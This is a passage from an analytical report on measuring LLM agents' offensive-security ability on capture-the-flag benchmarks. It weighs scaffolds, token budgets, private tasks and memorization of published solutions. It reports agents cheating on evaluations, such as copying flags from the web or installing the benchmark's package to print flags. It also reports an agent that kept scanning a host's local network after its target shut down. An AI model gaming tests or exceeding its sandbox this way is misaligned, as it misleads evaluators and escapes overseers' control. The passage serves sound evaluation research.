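| Unmodified agent, 20 rounds | 1 | 19.8 |
| 10 rounds | 1 | 17.3 |
| 30 rounds | 1 | 20.9 |
| Workflow refinement, 2 iterations | 1 | 22.8 |
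| Workflow refinement, 9 iterations | 1 | 22.6 |
| Self-training, 5 epochs | 1 | 19.2 |
| Self-training, 10 epochs | 1 | 19.4 |
| Repeated attempts | 10 | 29.0 |
| Prompt refinement | 10 | 29.3 |

Almost all of the improvement came from having ten tries. Wei and colleagues conclude that prompt refinement poses the greatest risk, but it solved only 0.3 more tasks than plain repetition after ten tries, and 0.9 more after five. Workflow refinement raised the number of tasks solved in a single attempt by three, partly because it eliminated badly formatted replies. Self-training added none in these counts, although the model trained for five epochs scored above the original on the pass@k curves.

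At Palisade, by contrast, rebuilding the agent helped more than retrying. Wei and colleagues started with an agent that already worked better, so there was probably less to fix. Retries also don't help an attacker whose target locks accounts after a few failures. Only the single-attempt rows apply to such targets, and the best gain in those rows is about 15%.

Wei and colleagues' confidence intervals reflect variation between runs but not the choice of the 36 test tasks. If those tasks were a random sample from a larger pool, a score of 81% would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

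Extra rounds solved few additional challenges on the two harder public sets. As the limit rose from 10 to 20 to 30 rounds, the average number of challenges solved in one attempt went from 5.1 to 6.5 to 6.8 out of 200 on the NYU set, and from 2.0 to 2.6 to 2.5 out of 40 on Cybench. The extra rounds mostly changed how the agent failed. On the NYU set, failures at the round limit fell from 131 to 73 per run, while failures from badly formatted replies rose from 14 to 61 and those from a full context window rose from 13 to 32.

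The NYU benchmark's flags are public, yet the model solved only about 3% of the challenges in one attempt, so this model, at least, did not recall many flags.

### Sampling settings and newer scaffolds

An evaluator can also leave the scaffold alone and change how the model generates text. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, using 50 challenges from NYU CTF Bench and varying the temperature, the maximum reply length, and top-p, which restricts the model to its more likely next words. Claude Sonnet 4 did best at a temperature of 1, solving 38 challenges, and the researchers conclude that randomness helps strong models explore.

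The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems. The default settings were a temperature of 1, a top-p of 1 and a maximum of 4,096 tokens per reply. Claude's best score in all three sweeps was the 38 it got with those defaults, so one lucky run could have produced all three peaks. At most of the lower top-p values, it solved 32 to 34. The effect was clearer for GPT-4.1, which fell from 20 solves to 10 when the maximum reply length doubled to 8,192 tokens.

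The temperature results are weak evidence against memorization. Claude showed no sign of the performance drop at high temperature that Schaeffer and colleagues found in heavily exposed models. But that drop was smallest for short answers, so the result doesn't rule out flag recall.

The largest recent scaffold comparisons used programming tasks and showed far smaller effects than Palisade's. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. Liu and Han found that no scaffold was consistently best. For example, OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model but led one of them by 14 points with another model.

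Stronger models may need less help from a harness. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared a minimal harness with a richer one and found that the gap between them narrowed steadily from older to newer Qwen models. The pattern was less regular for DeepSeek models, perhaps because the weakest could not use a complex harness and the strongest did not need one. All of these harnesses worked properly, whereas Palisade's first agent did not. If stronger models also need less help on CTFs, recent gains from elicitation probably come more from larger budgets than from better scaffolds.

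### Skill or released memory

None of this shows that the extra solves came from skill, since a better agent can also bring out what the model has memorized. In one of Palisade's runs, the agent contacted the web address of a different task from the one it was working on and returned that other task's flag. The address presumably came from the training data, and the agent's tools let it use the address to get the flag. The flag was wrong for the assigned task, but the same behavior would have counted as a solve on the other one.

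Turtayev and colleagues suspected that GPT models had seen part of the benchmark, and a separate flag-guessing test was inconclusive. They still believe the gains from better agents were genuine, and their ablation gives that view some support. A ten-second limit on commands doesn't stop a model from typing a flag it remembers, so the three tasks lost under that limit needed real computation, unless the losses were due to chance. But a model that remembers the method of attack and not the flag needs the same computation, so the ablation can't rule out that kind of memorization.

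The result is just as ambiguous when removing part of an agent's setup doesn't lower its score. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) gave one agent four different amounts of documentation about its tools and found that it still solved a large majority of challenges with much less documentation. The agent may have been robust to the loss, or it may not have needed the documentation because the model had already seen the challenges in training. The paper acknowledges that some of its material, from picoCTF and a public tutorial, may overlap with the model's training data.

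Sometimes a component added to the agent gives it access to solutions. CTFAgent's retrieval module draws on about 2,000 pieces of technical knowledge extracted from more than 1,000 write-ups. If one of those write-ups covers a test challenge, the module supplies its solution, and the resulting gain appears in the ablation as an improvement to the agent. Web access exposes solutions more directly. In 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials in Liu and Han's early runs with internet access, the agent downloaded the published fix for the bug it was supposed to repair. Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed internet access.

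Scaffolds can also influence how a model approaches a task. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which tested agents on reproducing the results of scientific papers, found that Claude Opus 4.5 read images in 3% of cases in one scaffold and 62% in another. A scaffold might similarly change how often a model relies on memory. But *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that in programming tasks, the model Kimi K3 tended across harnesses to write out from memory what it took to be a project's original fix, and later abandon it.

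Wei and colleagues' division of the tasks addresses a different problem, tuning an agent to the test. They chose workflows and collected training runs on the development tasks only. Palisade's researchers, by contrast, read logs from the 85 tasks, fixed what had gone wrong and measured the improvement on the same 85, so some of their changes may not help on other tasks. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends a pilot study and precautions against data leakage. Both halves of Wei and colleagues' split came from the same public picoCTF archive, so a model that had read write-ups for the archive could have seen solutions to either half. The split also doesn't guard against repeated attempts and prompt refinement, which are applied directly to the test tasks.

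An evaluator needs the same comparison of agents on tasks without published solutions. A test of CTFAgent in picoCTF 2024 came closer to this, because the contest is newer than either of its public test sets. CTFAgent solved 19 of the 46 challenges, while the older NYU agent solved 12. A better agent therefore seems to help on new challenges too, although seven challenges is a small margin and each agent also had its own tools and prompts.

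## Larger token budgets on unpublished tasks

A budget sweep changes only the token budget, whereas CTFAgent and the older agent in the picoCTF 2024 comparison differed in several ways at once. The evaluator gives a fixed model a set of unpublished challenges, lets the agent work for much longer than usual, and records how many tokens it had used when it found each flag. Because there should be no write-ups to memorize or look up, successes late in a run are an elicitation gain in the strict sense, which is the gain shown as 15 points in the hypothetical table. If the tasks really are unpublished, a budget sweep estimates that gain more cleanly than any other available method.

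### How private the tasks are

AISI's test suite once included publicly sourced challenges. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes at the time, tested OpenAI's o1 model. The UK suite then had 47 challenges, 15 from public sources and 32 developed privately.

The suite has since grown to 71 challenges in McFadyen and colleagues' work and 96 tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI calls the tasks in its budget study private, but doesn't say in its posts on the larger suites what happened to the 15 public challenges. McFadyen and colleagues list the 47-challenge and 71-challenge versions under one heading, which suggests that the larger grew out of the smaller. If all 15 public challenges remain, they make up 21% of the 71. Memorized write-ups could then account for up to 21 percentage points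 of a model's score, but any model that scores above 21% must have solved some private challenges too.

Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on the budget study, gives a stronger assurance about one of its own suites, the "Atomic Tasks." According to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, experts write these tasks to avoid overlap with public challenges, and the company keeps the designs private.

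Outsiders can't check either organization's account. AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. This keeps solutions off the web but also prevents anyone else from comparing the tasks with known challenges.

### The AISI and Irregular experiment

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to run agents for very long. According to AISI, many models stopped making progress early because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches. AISI and Irregular tested whether this was still true, using models released before and during November 2025. Each ran a subset of its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

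A budget of 50 million tokens covers everything the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent typically rereads its history on every turn. If that history is 100,000 tokens long, 50 million tokens allow about 500 turns. The history of a long run will also outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. AISI therefore used compaction, which condenses the older history so that the agent can keep working. Irregular did something similar.

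Larger budgets raised success rates for both older and newer models, and the newer models gained more. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluation capped at 10 million tokens would have made those tasks look too hard.

The 8% figure is approximate, because a task can seem to need a large budget by chance. If an agent solves a task within 10 million tokens in one run out of ten, then five runs will all fail to solve it within that budget 59% of the time (0.9^5). If one of them succeeds later, the task will look as if it required more tokens. AISI acknowledges that it had too few runs to estimate true success rates precisely, but enough to show that larger budgets help.

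AISI also found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For a budget of B tokens, this means

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(B)

where b is the gain per doubling. If b were 3 points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, which is 4.3 doublings, would add 13 points. Another 13 points would take a billion tokens. The pattern has to end somewhere, since no success rate can exceed 100%, but until then each further gain costs much more than the last.

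Irregular suggests judging a budget by its cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult challenges, both organizations found that this figure first fell and then rose as the budget grew, because almost every attempt fails on a small budget, while much of the extra money in a very large one goes to runs that are already following a wrong approach. Irregular's runs cost less than $1 on average for easier challenges and almost $100 for some of the hardest. An attacker who wants value for money would choose a budget near the lowest cost per success, but one who badly wants to break into a particular system might spend more.

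### Reading a cumulative success curve

McFadyen and colleagues present results like these as a cumulative success curve, which shows the share of runs that have succeeded by the time they have used t tokens. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens that run i has used when it first finds the flag. Then

Sᵢ(t) = 1 if run i succeeds and κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ(t)

where N is the number of runs. For example, suppose an agent makes five attempts at a challenge. Four succeed, after 1, 4, 12 and 40 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The curve is at 20% for a budget of 2.5 million tokens, 40% for 10 million and 80% for 50 million.

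One set of long runs therefore gives a score for every smaller budget, as long as the agent doesn't behave differently when it has fewer tokens. The scores at 10 million and 50 million tokens come from the same runs, so comparing them avoids a problem in the harness comparisons described earlier, where outcomes changed even when researchers reran the same set-up.

For the earlier CTF results, McFadyen and colleagues reused data that AISI had already collected. Each of the ten models made five attempts at each of the 71 challenges, or 355 runs per model. The agents learned whether they had succeeded but got no hints about partial progress. The researchers excluded these data from their analysis of feedback and repeated submissions because AISI had not collected them under the controlled design used for the paper's other benchmarks.

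All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. A cumulative curve can never fall, so McFadyen and colleagues needed a minimum slope to decide whether it was still rising. They measured the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [S(50M) − S(25M)] / log₁₀(2)

A curve counts as still rising if g is at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.30, the score has to rise by about 0.30 points between 25 and 50 million tokens. One success in 355 runs adds 0.28 points, so two late successes are enough. The result shows that every model still had some runs succeeding near the limit, but not that every model had much more to gain.

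A larger budget doesn't raise scores on every kind of test. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the same researchers found that raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

Newer models are also more efficient on the CTF challenges. Every model solved the same 27 of the 71 challenges in at least two of its five attempts. The fitted trend implies that the newest model needed about 60% fewer output tokens on those 27 than the oldest. Greater skill is the more likely explanation for such a drop on unpublished challenges. Memorization could produce the same drop on a public test set, because an agent that remembers the answer has less to work out.

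### Near the top of the private suite

AISI also expresses its results as time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

Two models released in April 2026 did far better. AISI's suite had six tasks that it estimated would take an expert 8 to 12 hours. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the token limit. AISI had human timings for only a few of these tasks, so some may be shorter or longer than it estimated.

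A model that solves the longest tasks can still fail others in the suite. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI assigns those levels by the experience a person would need, not by how long the task takes.

Scores near 100% make elicitation gains harder to measure. If a model already solves all six long tasks with 2.5 million tokens, a larger budget can't raise its score, even if the extra tokens would help a great deal on harder tasks. AISI capped its time-horizon series at 2.5 million tokens because of the same problem.

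AISI later estimated time horizons at both budgets. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model. The longest task in the suite had been 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate probably involves some extrapolation. The 2-hour estimate also looks low next to the near-perfect scores on tasks of eight hours or more. AISI appears to have taken it from a trend fitted across several models, which may explain the difference.

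Evaluators have responded by building harder tests. AISI now relies more on simulated company networks. It also found that the latest models scored higher on its narrow tasks when given 100 million tokens or more. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Irregular released a new benchmark of offensive tasks in June 2026 and that Wiz and Vals AI have been developing their own.

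### Private scores and the memorization claim

Scores on unpublished tasks have risen sharply, whereas they should have stayed low if models had improved on public CTFs mainly by memorizing solutions. According to AISI, models solved apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023, and the best models averaged 50% by late 2025. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview reached 73% on these tasks.

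Irregular reports a similar change. Models scored near zero on its hardest private tasks until mid-2025, then reached roughly 60% by late fall. Scores on the public Cybench set rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, even after its maintainers had lowered some older results because of contamination.

These private results can't be used to work out how much of Cybench's 72-point rise came from memorization, because the tasks differ from Cybench's in difficulty and style. Irregular's results also reflect several changes at once. Each point on its chart averages the best models available at the time, often with different scaffolds, and the company credits the recent jump to better reasoning, training data and tools. Memorization could still have added ten or twenty points to a particular public score while models were becoming much more skilled.

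The ten models McFadyen and colleagues tested can be compared more cleanly, since they all faced the same challenges with the same token limit. Newer models generally had higher success rates at 50 million tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between success rate and release order. Differences in token budget can't explain that pattern, and neither can published write-ups, except perhaps on any public challenges that remain in the suite. The newer models were better at solving the challenges, including at making use of a long run.

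The number of tokens needed to solve a task gives another clue. For each of 78 CTF tasks, AISI found the cheapest successful run by any of 11 models. Tasks that take people longer generally needed more tokens, even in these cheapest runs. Across these tasks and a set of software-engineering tasks, AISI fitted a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^p, with p between roughly 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. If agents had remembered the flags, the long tasks would have needed nearly as few tokens as the short ones, because submitting a flag takes only a few. The agents may still have remembered a method. But a similar chart for public challenges could help an evaluator find suspicious solves, such as an agent using only a few thousand tokens on a challenge that takes an expert a day.

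### How private tasks can still mislead

An unpublished task may not be very original. AISI's tasks cover web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering, as public CTFs do, and their writers may reuse a trick from a well-known challenge. A model that has read write-ups of similar challenges would then have an advantage. Much of that advantage should count as skill, by the earlier criterion of whether the knowledge still helps when the details change. The advantage would be misleading only if a private task closely copied a public one, and checking for that requires access to the tasks.

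Testing a closed model through its developer's interface can also expose the tasks, because the task descriptions and the agent's work pass through the developer's servers. AISI has tested models since 2023 and reuses a set of 70 tasks to compare new models with old ones. Developers may have promised not to train on this material, but AISI's and Irregular's posts about the results don't describe any such terms. If a developer did train on it, a later model could reproduce memorized solutions to unpublished tasks. A budget sweep would then measure both skill and memorization, as it can on a public test set.

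Leaked transcripts can't explain every success, however. An earlier model's transcript contains a working solution only if that model solved the task. When a model is the first to solve a task, as happened with AISI's expert-level tasks in 2025, it can't have copied the solution from an earlier model's transcript.

Open-weight models provide a further check because an evaluator can run them without sending anything to their developers. AISI tested two of them this way, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the 70 reused tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. If leaked tasks had greatly inflated the closed models' scores, GLM-5.2 should have been further behind. But the open-weight models had not caught up with Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, so this comparison can't rule out a leak that helped those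 two.

Even when solutions are kept off the web, an agent can find a shortcut inside the test environment. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that staff read transcripts by hand to make sure cheating has not inflated AISI's published scores.

In its budget experiments, AISI compared older and newer models with the same type of scaffold and concluded that the ability to use long runs depends on the model. But it couldn't measure precisely how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the scaffold, including compaction. Without compaction, an agent might stop making progress when its context window filled up, and an evaluator could mistake that for a limit of the model.

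AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a test of a better scaffold with the base model fixed. Staff spent two weeks improving an agent's instructions, command-line tool and overall design. The new agent scored nearly 10 points higher with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a non-optimized scaffold needed, which is equivalent to doubling the token budget about three times. AISI's account doesn't make clear whether it measured these gains on the tasks it had used to tune the agent. If it did, the gains may be smaller on other tasks.

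Whether a gain comes from more tokens or a better scaffold matters for estimating what an attacker could do with a model, but not for separating elicitation from memorization. McFadyen and colleagues used a single simple type of scaffold for their main experiments and treat their results as a lower bound, since a better scaffold might achieve more with the same number of tokens.

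## Experiments that add or withhold published solutions

A budget sweep on private tasks varies how much work the agent can do while keeping solutions away from it. An evaluator can also fix the budget and challenges and vary the agent's access to solutions. The evaluator can easily add a solution by pasting a write-up into the prompt or giving the agent web access. Evaluators can't remove a solution from a finished model, so they have instead told the model to submit flags without doing the work or to ignore what it remembers.

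### Asking for flags without the work

Turtayev and colleagues, whose agent solved 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF tasks, worried that contamination explained their results, because they had scored far above earlier researchers with somewhat similar agents. They told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks and gave it 12 turns on each. It got nine flags right, seven of them in only one or two turns, which the researchers took as a sign that those tasks were straightforward. Two of the seven were for the same challenge, which appears twice in the benchmark, so the agent succeeded on eight different challenges.

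This count can include flags the model didn't memorize. Some beginners' challenges put the flag in the task description behind a simple code, such as shifting each letter by 13 places. A capable model can decode that without running a command, and its answer then looks the same as a recalled flag. The count could also miss memorized flags, because an agent that does no work never opens the challenge files, and something in those files might prompt the model to recall the flag. Running the same test on unpublished challenges of similar difficulty would show how many flags a model can get without running commands or having memorized them.

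The test can't detect remembered methods at all, because the instruction rules out carrying out an attack.

The result suggests a limit on the simplest kind of memorization, which is recalling the flag itself. If all nine flags that the model produced on request came from memory, they would explain nine of the final agent's 81 solves. The true number could be higher, since other prompts or more attempts might have drawn out more flags.

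After the experiment, the researchers still suspect partial contamination, which they say might explain why the GPT models started ahead of Google's Gemini models.

### Telling an agent to ignore what it knows

Lee and colleagues let the agent work normally but told it not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and to rely on its own reasoning. They tested this on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench with D-CIPHER, in which one model plans and another carries out the plan. Each model had up to three attempts per challenge. GPT-4.1 fell from 26 solves to 17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 23 to 18, a combined relative drop of 29%. They conclude that a significant portion of D-CIPHER's success on this benchmark probably came from recalling or reconstructing known solutions.

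The drop is small enough that chance could explain it. If the two sets of 360 results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.136 × 0.864/360 + 0.097 × 0.903/360) ≈ 0.024

The solve rate fell by 0.039, or about 1.6 standard errors. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur about one time in ten if the instruction had no effect.

But the agents attempted the same challenges both times, so a better calculation would use only the challenges whose outcome changed. Lee and colleagues don't report that number, but their totals limit what it could be. If the agents lost 14 solves with the instruction and gained none, the drop is 14/√14, or 3.7 standard errors. If they lost 24 and gained 10, it is 14/√34, or 2.4. At the extreme, if they solved entirely different challenges each time, it is 14/√84, or 1.5. The published totals are therefore consistent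 with either strong or weak evidence of an effect.

Even a real drop would be hard to interpret. Taken literally, the instruction bans everything the model learned in training, including how to write a Python script. Lee and colleagues meant to leave ordinary security knowledge available, but a model might still avoid a standard technique or give up sooner. They also intended the instruction to discourage agents from searching the web for earlier solutions, not just from recalling them. They tested it only on NYU CTF Bench. Testing it on unpublished challenges would have shown how much it hurts an agent that has no solutions to recall.

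The opposite problem is that a model told to ignore what it remembers may keep using it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 201 forecasting questions about events the models had probably read about in training and 276 about events after their training data ended. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The models did much better on the older questions, though they would have done equally well on both groups if the instruction had worked. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between forecasting with knowledge of the outcome and forecasting without it.

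Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, because the older questions might have been easier. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered that period, but GPT-5.1's did not. The comparison used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither had seen.

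The forecasts benefited from knowledge of later events even though about 98% to 99% of the models' written explanations didn't mention those events. Models trained specifically for reasoning mentioned them least and had the largest remaining gaps.

A remembered CTF flag may be easier to suppress than a remembered outcome in forecasting. An agent has to write out the exact flag to score, and a model could decline to do that, whereas even a vague memory can shift a probability. A remembered method is more like the forecasting case, because it can influence where the agent looks first without appearing in its explanation. Lee and colleagues' count of 14 lost solves could therefore overstate memorization, if the instruction suppressed ordinary skill, or understate it, if the models kept using remembered methods.

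### Web search as a tool and an answer key

Lee and colleagues also tried adding solutions. They gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and ran it with three models on the same 180 challenges. The solve rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 to 130 solves out of 540. In the logs they found 71 cases of what they count as cheating. In 63 of them, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it found and used a write-up. On the challenge 1nsayne, the agent installed the benchmark's own Python package, which contains every flag, and printed the one it needed.

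Search also has legitimate uses. Lee and colleagues describe a run on a binary-exploitation challenge, target_practice, in which the agent searched for common challenge types and techniques. It read a general tutorial, recognized the kind of flaw in the program and exploited it. But D-CIPHER also solved target_practice without search, so this example doesn't show that search raised the score.

The researchers changed the prompt as well as the tools, instructing the agent to begin every plan with a web search for "techniques and solutions" relevant to that type of challenge. This may have made lookups more common than they would be with internet access alone. CAISI found only four lookups in its Cybench transcripts from eleven models, though it used a different agent and benchmark.

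The 71 cases can't be subtracted from the 130 solves. That would leave 59, fewer than the 68 the agent managed without search. Lee and colleagues counted cheating across all the logs, while a solve means a model succeeded at least once in three attempts, so several cases may involve the same challenge. The agent may also have looked up flags for challenges it could have solved itself, in which case the lookup added nothing to the score.

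### Blocking the solution pages

To separate the effect of general search from that of access to published solutions, an evaluator needs a third version of the agent that can search the web but can't open pages containing solutions to the test challenges. Suppose this version solved 85 challenges, compared with 68 for the agent without search and 130 for the agent with unrestricted search. General search would then account for 17 of the additional solves, and access to solutions for the other 45. Both agents with search would need the same prompt, or the comparison would again involve two changes at once.

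In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) let an agent search the web but filtered out results that mentioned the flag or linked to known write-ups. Their benchmark, DeepRed, has ten challenges with public write-ups, and in each one the agent must break into a complete virtual machine. The researchers checked runs by hand and found that the filter had removed everything directly related to the challenges.

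In tests by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, the best of ten models with filtered search, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed an average of 35% of the steps in each challenge. The researchers didn't test the models with unfiltered search, so their results don't show how much the filter lowered scores. They also acknowledge that the models may have seen the write-ups in training, which a search filter can't prevent.

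A filter on search results is not enough if the agent can fetch pages in other ways. Lee and colleagues' agent opened write-ups from the command line and downloaded a package that contained the flags. DeepRed puts the agent's machine and the target on a private network to prevent this. But in one run, after the target had shut down, the agent kept going on the host computer and started scanning the local network. Al-Kaswan and colleagues stopped it and fixed the fault.

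Another approach is to let the agent search and sort the results by what it found. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, did this with six sets of medical questions. They ran an agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, with and without search. They then separated the questions by whether its searches had returned pages associated with the benchmarks, such as dataset and exam-preparation sites.

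Their largest estimate of inflation is about 4 percentage points, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 15.4% on these without search and 24.8% with it. On the questions where its searches returned no benchmark-related pages, it scored 20.8%, 4 points below its overall score with search.

This method assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their results suggest that this isn't always true. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent scored 88.0% when its searches had returned benchmark-related pages and 92.8% when they had not. On questions where it retrieved the answer itself, it scored about 96%. The benchmark-related pages are unlikely to have made the agent worse. It probably searched longer on harder questions, which gave it more chances to find them. Blocking the pages avoids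 this problem because the evaluator, not the agent's behavior, determines which runs can access them.

### Write-ups as hints

Search experiments do not separate copied flags from copied methods. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, gave agents write-ups with the flags removed. CTF-Dojo is a collection of 658 old challenges set up so that agents can practice on them and produce training data. The team collected 8,361 write-ups and matched 252 of them to 150 of the challenges, or 23%. Two of the researchers checked the matched write-ups by hand. When a challenge had a match, the team put one write-up in the prompt and told the agent to use it as inspiration.

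Across six models, the average number of solves rose from 168 to 217. Zhuo and colleagues highlight the largest relative gain, 64%, which came from the weakest model, Qwen3-14B, whose solve rate rose from 12.9% to 21.1%. Both figures understate how much a write-up helps, because 508 of the 658 challenges had no hint and their prompts did not change. If results on those challenges stayed the same on average, all 49 extra solves came from the 150 challenges with hints, a gain of about 33 percentage points. The last column below shows this gain for each model.

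| Model | Solved without hints | Solved with hints | Extra solves | Implied gain on the 150 hinted challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 46.4% | 67 | 45 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.0% | 39.7% | 44 | 29 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 30.4% | 33.9% | 23 | 15 points |
| Qwen3-Coder | 23.9% | 32.5% | 57 | 38 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.2% | 24.3% | 47 | 31 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.9% | 21.1% | 54 | 36 points |

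These figures estimate how much a challenge-specific method helps an agent that still has to carry out the attack, which the flag-guessing test can't measure. The gains are large, but the models still failed many challenges when given an explanation of the solution. The gains also don't clearly track model strength. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model, gained the most, but DeepSeek gained less than half as much as the much weaker Qwen3-14B.

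Zhuo and colleagues also varied the challenges' environments between attempts. They changed port numbers and file paths, added useless code, and generated new flags for challenges that create them while running, so a remembered flag would fail on those challenges. Over four attempts per challenge, Qwen3-Coder still solved more challenges with the changes (211) than without them (169). This doesn't rule out memorization, because the changes also helped agents get past faulty set-ups, where one configuration might work after another had failed.

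### Training on solved challenges

CTF-Dojo was mainly meant for training models. Zhuo and colleagues trained three smaller Qwen3 models on 486 successful runs by DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, some of them made with hints. They tested the trained models on 323 tasks from InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.9% of the tasks on the first attempt, up from 20.3% before this training. Its score rose from 60.0% to 83.5% on InterCode-CTF, from 4.7% to 10.4% on NYU CTF Bench, and from 5.0% to 17.5% on Cybench, or five more of its 40 tasks.

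This isn't an elicitation gain, because training changes the weights. Whether the gain reflects skill or memorization depends on how well the researchers kept the test challenges out of the training set. They say they removed any overlap and mention three challenges they took out by hand. Even with exact matches removed, a training challenge could use the same trick as a test challenge, but reusing a trick this way mostly counts as skill.

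The hints created another possible leak. Zhuo and colleagues deleted the write-up text from the runs before training, and two of them checked a random 20% to confirm that the agents' reasoning didn't repeat or paraphrase it. If these steps worked, the training runs gave the models no direct access to solutions for the test tasks. But the original Qwen3 models may have read write-ups of those tasks before this training, which could have made them better at using that memory, as a better scaffold can. The 11.6-point gain is good evidence that practice on one set of challenges helps on another, but some of the gain could come from write-ups the models had already read.

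### Retrieval from a store of write-ups

CTFAgent, the system with separate modules for tools and retrieval, gives the agent short technical notes instead of a whole write-up. According to *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, it searches a store of these notes at two points in a run. When the agent reads a program's code, the retrieval module finds similar vulnerable code and returns notes about the likely flaw. When the agent proposes an attack, the module returns notes on how to carry it out, often with an example.

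For InterCode-CTF, the paper also counts challenges where the agent identified the vulnerability but didn't get the flag. With both modules, the agent found the right approach on 82 challenges and solved 73. Without retrieval, it found the right approach on 76 and solved 59. Removing the notes reduced correct approaches by six and solves by 14, which suggests that the notes helped mainly with execution. With only one run per version, part of this difference may be chance.

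Some of the notes may come from write-ups of the test challenges. The paper draws on write-ups from more than 700 contests on CTFtime, a site that also lists CSAW, the source of NYU CTF Bench. It selects 1,084 write-ups by length, text format and the presence of a challenge description, but none of these criteria excludes write-ups of the test challenges. If the store contains one, a search for similar code is likely to return it.

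Two details make direct copying less likely. The prompt used to produce the notes specified knowledge that would apply to similar challenges, which should have removed some specific details. Retrieval without better tools also added no solves on the NYU set. If the store had contained ready-made solutions to many of those 200 challenges, it should have helped with at least a few, unless the basic tools prevented the agent from using them. A direct test would be to delete every note taken from a test challenge's own write-up and rerun the agent.

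CTFKnow, drawn from the same notes, is a set of 3,992 questions about CTF techniques. Half are multiple-choice, and the other half are open-ended questions on the same material. GPT-4o answered 87.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but only 50.7% of the open-ended ones. Five undergraduate CTF players scored 63.3% on a sample of the multiple-choice questions and 32.7% on a sample of the open-ended ones. The paper concludes that models know most of the techniques but struggle to match them to a situation.

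The multiple-choice scores probably overstate what the models know. The prompt used to write the questions specified wrong options with "very obvious mistakes", so a model could often eliminate them without knowing the technique. The open-ended questions are closer to what an agent faces in a challenge. GPT-4o's accuracy on them fell from nearly 80% for questions drawn from the easiest challenges to about 45% for those drawn from the hardest. The underlying write-ups were public, so a model can't always produce a published method when needed.

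Even a correct open-ended answer doesn't show that the model memorized a write-up, because it may have learned the technique from a manual or another challenge. The questions also omit the challenge's name, and in a real test the name might help a model remember the solution.

### What an added solution reveals about memory

If a hint turns a failure into a solve, the model probably couldn't recall enough of the solution by itself. The CTF-Dojo results therefore provide some evidence against widespread memorization. The 150 challenges with hints all had public write-ups, and some date from more than ten years ago, yet the implied gain from hints was about 33 points. The same reasoning applies to the additional challenges that D-CIPHER solved with web search after failing them in up to three attempts without it.

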